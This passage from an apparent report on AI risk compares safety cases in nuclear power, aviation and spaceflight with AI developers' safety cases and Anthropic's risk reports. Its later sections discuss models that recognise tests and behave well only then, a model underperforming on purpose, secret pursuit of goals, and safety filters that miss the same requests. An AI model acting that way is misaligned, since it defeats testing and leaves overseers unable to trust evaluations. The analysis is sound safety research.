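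Both writers are campaigners reporting on their own efforts, and neither compared how similar politicians responded to a blunt message and a cautious one. They have some support from September 2026, when "could kill us all" brought more calls for action in three days than years of milder statements had. The anonymous House Democrat, who trusted a speaker less after hearing a blunt prediction, is evidence on the other side.

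Much of this dispute comes from using "hedging" to mean both hiding an estimate and admitting uncertainty about one. Soares's complaint is a good one against witnesses who hide their estimates, but it doesn't apply to Turner's "roughly one in three", which is openly imprecise and still alarming. The House Democrat's complaint about extreme predictions suggests giving the reasons before the number, but it doesn't justify giving a low figure if the speaker's honest figure is high.

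### Attention and credibility

The warnings of autumn 2026 won attention. The Washington Examiner reported that Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI in light of the concerns Coxon had raised. But the Hugging Face attack came two months before Coxon's post, and without it the post might have drawn as little notice as earlier ones. Incidents also influenced the White House. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the administration took a more active stance on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved government systems. The president had earlier dismissed the fears as a hoax, but his administration now wanted to hear about the incidents.

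It is too early to say who kept their credibility. Coxon resigned three months ago, and the deadline he gave in September, the end of the decade, is four years away. His "more likely than not" estimate and Turner's estimate of one in three have no deadline. Coxon's estimate also applies only to the "current path," which the country would leave if Congress passed a strong law. Kokotajlo's forecast, however, can be checked in December 2028, when most of the senators who heard it will still be in office.

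## Safety submissions in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor switched off until the operator produces a convincing written submission, whereas a senator who finds a witness unconvincing can vote for a law that may take years to pass.

### From rules to arguments

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw American reactors until 1975, required designers to consider a set of "credible" accidents, such as a loss of outside power, and include equipment to cope with each. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that engineers used their judgement to decide which accidents were credible, and left out remote events such as a meteor strike. Designers who met the requirement did not have to present a safety argument or state how much risk remained.

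Britain instead adopted safety cases, in which the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it will meet them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A rulebook covers only the hazards its writers foresaw, and an operator that has followed every rule may stop looking for others. The drawback of a safety case is that the operator writes it and already knows which conclusion it wants.

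### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate of the damage a worst-case reactor accident could do, but had no good way to estimate how likely one was. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist. A 1965 update estimated even greater damage because reactors had grown. A contractor put the annual probability of catastrophe somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion, and the AEC shelved the report. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for it in 1970, the AEC refused and promised a new study.

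Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led that study, usually called by its report number, WASH-1400. He warned at the start that the results might not be very accurate. His team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

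Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. Now suppose the same crew services both pumps, and one time in 1,000 makes a mistake that disables both. The core then melts about once in 900,000 years, or eleven times as often. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single mistake a common-cause failure, and an analyst who studies each pump separately will miss it.

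The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC as regulator, published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to kill nobody. For 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year. The executive summary gave the same odds for a meteor killing that many people in an American population centre.

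The comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A table elsewhere in the summary gave 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that continued for 30 years, after an accident with a one-in-a-million annual chance at each reactor. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the chance of the meteor strike. The team noted that 170 cases would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers such a population would have anyway, but the people who developed them would still be ill.

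Notes under the summary's graphs put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, but the tables gave single figures. Rasmussen's team also wrote that a "broader segment of society" should decide whether the risk was acceptable. Officials were less cautious. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, whereas Rasmussen's team had to guess at many of its inputs, so the comparison made the estimate sound more certain than it was. The NRC's later history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), concedes that the team presented its low probabilities with "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

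### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study team had not managed to quantify common-cause failures.

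The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They might be too high because Rasmussen's team had not accounted for workers improvising to bring a plant under control, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. But the reviewers were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, so the probabilities might also be too low.

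People easily mistake a finding like this for a claim that reactors are dangerous. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis had to explain that his group thought Rasmussen had understated the uncertainty but had no reason to think he had understated the risk. Some of the study's defenders agreed about the uncertainty. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's average estimate was probably too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

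Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most harshly, and it was by far the most widely read part. Lewis told the commissioners that it was a public statement that reactors were safe, rather than a summary. The group also found that the main report was too hard to follow for outside experts to check properly, and that Rasmussen's team had evaded some valid criticisms.

The reviewers still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could show. The group printed his doubt in a footnote to the sentence endorsing the method.

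On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method for comparisons, such as which of two designs is safer. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent the statement to the heads of three congressional subcommittees. The commissioners told staff to send the statement and the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, attach both to any future copy, and find out which licensing decisions had relied on the figures.

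Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about, though it had not predicted this exact sequence. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding, which was the study's most useful warning. The public argument was about the study's comparison of reactor accidents with meteor strikes.

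The accident was also weak evidence about the main estimate. American reactors had by then run for perhaps 400 reactor-years. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within 400 is about 2%. If melts are five times as frequent, the chance is about 10%.

### Publishing the spread

In 1990 the NRC published a successor to Rasmussen's study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. The NRC included uncertainty estimates to answer the criticism of the first study. The available data and models were not enough to answer some questions, such as how a containment building would behave under extreme pressure, so the project assembled panels of specialists from laboratories, industry and universities to address them. Wheeler and colleagues (1989) describe the process in *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*.

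Each panel gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. Analysts drew a value from every distribution, ran the set through the event and fault trees, and repeated this many times to get a spread of results. NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of the report, shows the middle 90% of the spread for each plant as a bar, with the upper end ten to a hundred times the lower end. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the median chance of core damage was about one in a million per year, but the upper end was above one in 100,000.

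A regulator can use a bar showing the uncertainty in a plant's estimated risk to judge how likely it is that the risk exceeds a limit, and to see when two plants are too close to rank. The bars for the Surry plant in Virginia and the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee mostly overlapped, but a single figure for each would have made one look clearly safer than the other.

The bars could not include hazards that nobody had analysed. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for leaks through the seals of the main cooling pumps, and adding them raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. The plant's total estimated risk still fell, mainly because its owner had improved the equipment. The NRC therefore put a warning under its graphs to treat any figure below one in 100,000 per year with caution, because of events the analysts had not considered. That warning is worth copying because it gives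 the level below which the estimates are less trustworthy.

The NRC was just as open about disagreement over earthquakes. Two research groups had used different methods to estimate how often large ones strike the eastern United States. The NRC considered both methods sound and published their results separately instead of averaging them. It also had outsiders check the work before finalizing it. The first draft, in 1987, drew about 800 pages of public comment, and the NRC revised it so much in response that it told people to stop using the original.

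### A thousandfold disagreement

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s, but Bartel reports that it backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among NASA's working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among its managers.

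By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were.

Feynman later described in a memoir asking three engineers and a manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but gave a figure of 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

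The managers seem to have been confident partly because they assumed that a vehicle carrying people had to be safe. Feynman quoted a NASA paper's argument that, because people flew on the Shuttle, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Managers also took comfort from earlier flights. Hot gas had burned a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong.

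On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather because the seals might fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

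### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to excerpts from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

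Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009. An excerpt from his report in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Those labels accurately showed anyone who read the list that the work was unfinished. But Haddon-Cave found that the company did not tell the Ministry of Defence how much it had left open, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the company's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those BAE Systems had not properly dealt with.

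Haddon-Cave concluded that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case then gathered support for that assumption instead of examining how the aircraft might kill its crew. The Nimrod had leaked fuel for decades, and people had grown used to the leaks, much as NASA's managers had grown used to burned seals. Hardly any of the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' base, who knew most about the leaks, had heard of the safety case. Haddon-Cave also complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not tell which mattered.

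He proposed calling the documents "risk cases". The ministry rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues, and a new name alone would probably not have stopped anyone from assuming that the system was safe. He also took more practical advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, who wanted writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to say where more work is needed.

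An *open doubt*, which safety engineers call a defeater, is a known and unresolved reason why a safety argument might fail. If the first slide that afternoon had listed the Nimrod's open doubts, officials would have found it much harder to sign.

### How much risk is tolerable

Even a good safety case leaves some risk. In 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a framework for judging that risk in nuclear power. It later extended the framework to other industries.

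| One person's chance of death per year | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The ageing dam described earlier had a 2% chance of failing in ten years, or about 1 in 500 per year. For someone who would certainly die if it failed, that is twenty times the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. A new spillway and an alarm system that cut this person's ten-year risk to 0.1% would bring the annual risk down to the limit, but the operator would still have to look for further improvements.

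British courts have held since a 1949 coal-mining case that an operator must make a safety improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. A second spillway that halved the risk would save an average of 0.05 lives a year, or two over 40 years. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. The operator would have to build the spillway if it cost £5 million, but probably not if it cost £100 million.

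The calculation depends on the estimate of risk. The engineers had admitted that their original 2% could easily be 10%. If their figure is five times too low, the benefit is £20 million. An operator that reports only its best estimate can therefore avoid an improvement that the law might require.

Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors, expects the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 per year at any site. These limits were not designed for AI, but they can be compared with the forecasting tournament's figures. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and the specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. The superforecasters' figure is within HSE's limit for a member of the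 public, and the specialists' is above it. Both are well above ONR's limit for an accident that kills 100 or more people, so the risk would fail the nuclear standard whichever group was right.

### Who accepts the rest

People who live near a reactor don't approve its safety case, so a public body has to decide for them. In Britain the operator makes the safety case and stays legally responsible for the plant, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether the plant can run. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, under which nuclear accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. That is about 1 in 1.6 million per year, based on the 1969 death rates in Rasmussen's summary. Both countries decided how much risk was tolerable before an operator submitted a calculation, which makes it harder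 to choose a standard that the plant already meets.

The record of known hazards matters as much as the limit. Engineers had documented the Shuttle's burned seals and the Nimrod's open hazards before anyone died, but the people responsible could approve the launch and the safety case without reading about them. Lewis's group found the flaws in Rasmussen's study before Three Mile Island because a congressman had asked for an independent review, and the reviewers had a year to read the study and no stake in its conclusion.

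Haddon-Cave recalled in UK Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the British government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. In 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. Named officers, known as duty holders, are now personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate, and must refer upwards any risk they cannot make tolerable. They therefore have a strong reason to ask, before signing, which hazards are still unresolved.

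## How much safety the evidence can support

An officer who accepts a risk of one in a million must trust that someone can show the risk is that small. Testing can rarely show this, and the chance that the safety argument is wrong often matters more than the risk it describes.

### Tests without a failure

If engineers test a reactor's shutdown system 300 times and it works every time, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A system that failed at a rate of 1 in 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 tests. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

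| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule works only if the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next, and representative, meaning that each situation comes up as often in testing as in real use.

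A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure. But nobody can test for a failure rate this low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

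Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit another way. If someone with no prior knowledge of a program watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

A good record with earlier products justifies less confidence in the next one than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%. Even that figure assumes the next product resembles the last ten, but AI developers try to make each model more capable than the one before.

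Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by relying less on the software. The designers of Britain's Sizewell B reactor wanted its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Later tests supported the weaker claim.

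### Doubt about the argument

Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and others at City University London studied how to handle the doubt that remains after an expert makes a claim like the one about Sizewell, with the result published in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000. The expert has made no claim about the other 1%, so the worst possibility is that the system is then certain to fail. The overall chance of failure is at most:

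0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101, or about 1%

If an expert is 99% confident that the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, the overall probability could still be about 1%, because catastrophe could be certain if the expert is wrong. In general, if the doubt is x and the claimed limit is y, the worst case is (1 − x)y + x. Almost all of the 1% comes from the doubt, so lowering the claimed limit to 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would barely change the total, but halving the doubt would almost halve it. To support an overall limit of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the limit of 1 in 10,000.

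Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to scientific reports on global catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Bishop and colleagues' formula is the special case in which a flaw makes catastrophe certain.

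Scientific arguments probably fail more often than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

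### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues' main example was particle physics. Before an earlier American collider opened, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would turn the Earth into strange matter too. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they reported.

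The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So a flawed safety argument can still reach a sound conclusion, and assuming that every flaw means disaster will usually be far too pessimistic.

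For the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, the fear was that it would create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each of which mattered only if the ones before it failed:

1. Several theories imply that such black holes would quickly evaporate.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have been stopped inside the Earth and other bodies, which have survived.
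3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Backup arguments like these are the best way to address doubt about any one of them, as long as no single mistake would invalidate them all.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. A number that small is of little use to a judge or minister because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

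Ord and colleagues asked how low the collider's risk had to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 required a chance of disaster below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted further analysis. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that is little evidence about whether the risk was 10^−40 or one in a million.

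### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument can raise that figure much more than it can lower it, because the figure is already close to zero. For a risk of 30%, critics can fairly object that doubt might just as well lower the figure as raise it.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection has little to do with AI, where worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

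Bishop and colleagues call their worst case too conservative to be useful on its own, so they relax it by adding test results. In the table, an expert starts out 99% confident that the chance of failure is at most 0.05%.

| Failure-free trials | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

The figure drops quickly because a system that always fails would fail its first trial. After 50 trials without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails rarely enough to have passed them. But the worst case never falls below the expert's original 0.05%, however long testing continues.

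The worst case can fall further if the expert thinks the system might have no faults at all. If the expert gives that a 50% chance, 1,000 good trials bring the worst case down to 0.019%. A 50% chance is reasonable for a simple program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it would be hard to defend for a large language model, since developers already know that such models make mistakes.

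Later researchers have extended the method. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst cases for collections of starting beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to release self-driving cars in stages, so that few people are exposed at first and each period of safe driving justifies a larger release. AI developers could stage releases in the same way to limit harm from failures that are frequent and survivable, but this offers much less protection against a catastrophe that becomes possible only once a model is very capable or in use everywhere.

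### What changes with AI

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on a model without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. Also suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognise tests and behaves well only during them. If the 0.1% bound is otherwise reliable, the worst-case chance of failure is 10% + 0.1% − 0.01%, or about 10%. Three million tests without a failure would still leave it at about 10%.

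Bishop and colleagues' relaxation doesn't help with a model that behaves well only when tested. Their clean trials rule out systems that fail often, but such a model will pass every trial. The developer needs different evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from real work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points to one approach, which is to run a new model on requests that users have already made. This probably makes the tests harder to recognise, though future users may ask for different things.

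Tests can also be less independent than they look. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and all the versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 10%, a hundred times higher. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models had no failures on certain question templates, which put their failure rates below about 5 in a million. But where models did fail, the failures often clustered around a few particular numbers in the questions. A tester who happened to leave out those numbers would have overestimated the models' reliability.

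Repeating the same question is still worthwhile because a model's answers vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a model each prompt 100 times and found harmful answers that one to three attempts would have missed. Repetition shows how often a model fails on a known prompt, but not how it handles untested prompts.

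The number of uses matters too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often use a released model orders of magnitude more times than its developer tested it. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The paper proposes measuring how close a model comes to failing in small tests and extrapolating to larger numbers of uses. This requires much less testing but depends on the trend continuing.

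Safeguards can also fail together without a shared mistake like the one that disabled both pumps in the reactor example. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same request one time in 10,000. But if one dangerous request in ten is hard to spot, and each filter independently misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others, each still misses 1% overall, while both miss one request in 1,000, ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two filters trained on similar data could easily miss the same requests.

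The last difficulty is that a safety case may miss some routes to harm. Suppose one covers five routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 20,000. If there is a 1% chance that the developer has missed a serious route, and a missed route has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is twenty times the risk from the five listed routes combined.

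Li and colleagues offer a way to estimate the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. Their method builds on one that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. In its simplest form, if 50 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 50/1,000, or 5%. Their version gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough.

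One method puts an upper limit on the chance that an AI system will fail in a new way. In a test on records of AI coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds, it took about 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That limit is useful for finding ordinary bugs but far too high to support a safety claim about catastrophe. Lowering it to one in a million would take at least 3 million sessions, even if no new kind of failure appeared in any of them. The method also assumes that the model behaves in testing as it will in real use.

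### Putting a number on confidence

A few researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an AI safety case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model would not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The conclusion of this part is that, if criminals used the model for a new type of attack, the developer could detect this and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims based on evidence support this conclusion, along with four assumptions that connect the evidence to it.

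The product method calculates overall confidence by multiplying the confidence in each component, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on overall confidence whether or not the components are independent. With illustrative figures that included 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, the product method gave 20% and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

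Being 95% confident in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. Multiplying the seven confidence levels gives 0.993^7, or 95.2%, and subtracting the seven doubts from 1 gives 1 − 7 × 0.007, or 95.1%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for claims about how people and institutions will respond to an attack nobody has seen. Even 95% would be too low for catastrophic risk, because the remaining 5% of doubt puts the worst-case risk at 5% or more.

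Under these methods, each additional uncertain step lowers the overall score, so a developer who states every assumption scores worse than one who leaves some out. A regulator who set a minimum score would therefore reward developers for leaving assumptions unstated. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might raise the score, much as Giddings and Mangano's backup arguments did.

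They also propose simulating an expert panel with language models so that others can reproduce the component figures. Reproducible figures would be easier to check, but the models could repeat the same mistake every time.

Researchers have more recently been warier of giving numbers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They declined to publish probabilities because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant skills on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind's case also did not rule out that the model had underperformed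 on purpose.

The reviewers also found a route to harm that the case seemed to rule out. DeepMind had assumed that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do severe damage, but the reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp. The case replaces DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a numerical threshold. That makes the claim easier to test, but according to the paper, the case is too immature for anyone to calculate confidence in it.

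Declining to give a probability seems right when the inputs would be guesses, but "weak support" leaves an official unsure how weak the support is. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also reached a more practical conclusion, that testing a model's behaviour without understanding how it works inside can't by itself provide the assurance that such a high-stakes decision needs. On that basis, an official can ask the developer for other evidence before approving a release.

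## AI developers' risk reports and their outside reviews

An official needs to know what a developer has already claimed before asking it for more evidence. Anthropic has the fullest public record, a series of risk reports that assess the catastrophic risk from its own models. METR, the evaluator whose president testified to the Senate in September 2026, has reviewed several of these reports and has sometimes accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

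### One risk, many wordings

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a Claude model would take misaligned actions, roughly those its developers would object to, that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Bowman added that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the rating described models with safeguards in place.

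The company has since rated the same kind of risk in longer reports, updates on individual models, and system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

| Date | Document | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Report on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update on Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
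| By July 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Remains" low |
| June 2026 | System card for Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | System card for Opus 5 | Very low for Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Full risk report | Low, up from very low |

Anthropic described Fable 5's risk as low in the model's own system card, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 refers back to an assessment of "very low". Anthropic has also kept a rating unchanged while reporting that risk had increased. In April, it said that the risk had risen and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but it still rated the risk "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 did much the same in June, so an official who tracked only the rating would have missed both increases.

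Anthropic did fix one sentence in the April update. A reader had complained that it seemed to promise a way to solve alignment problems in general, so the company narrowed it to the failures it had found in Mythos Preview.

### How the August argument works

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It addresses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal and covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

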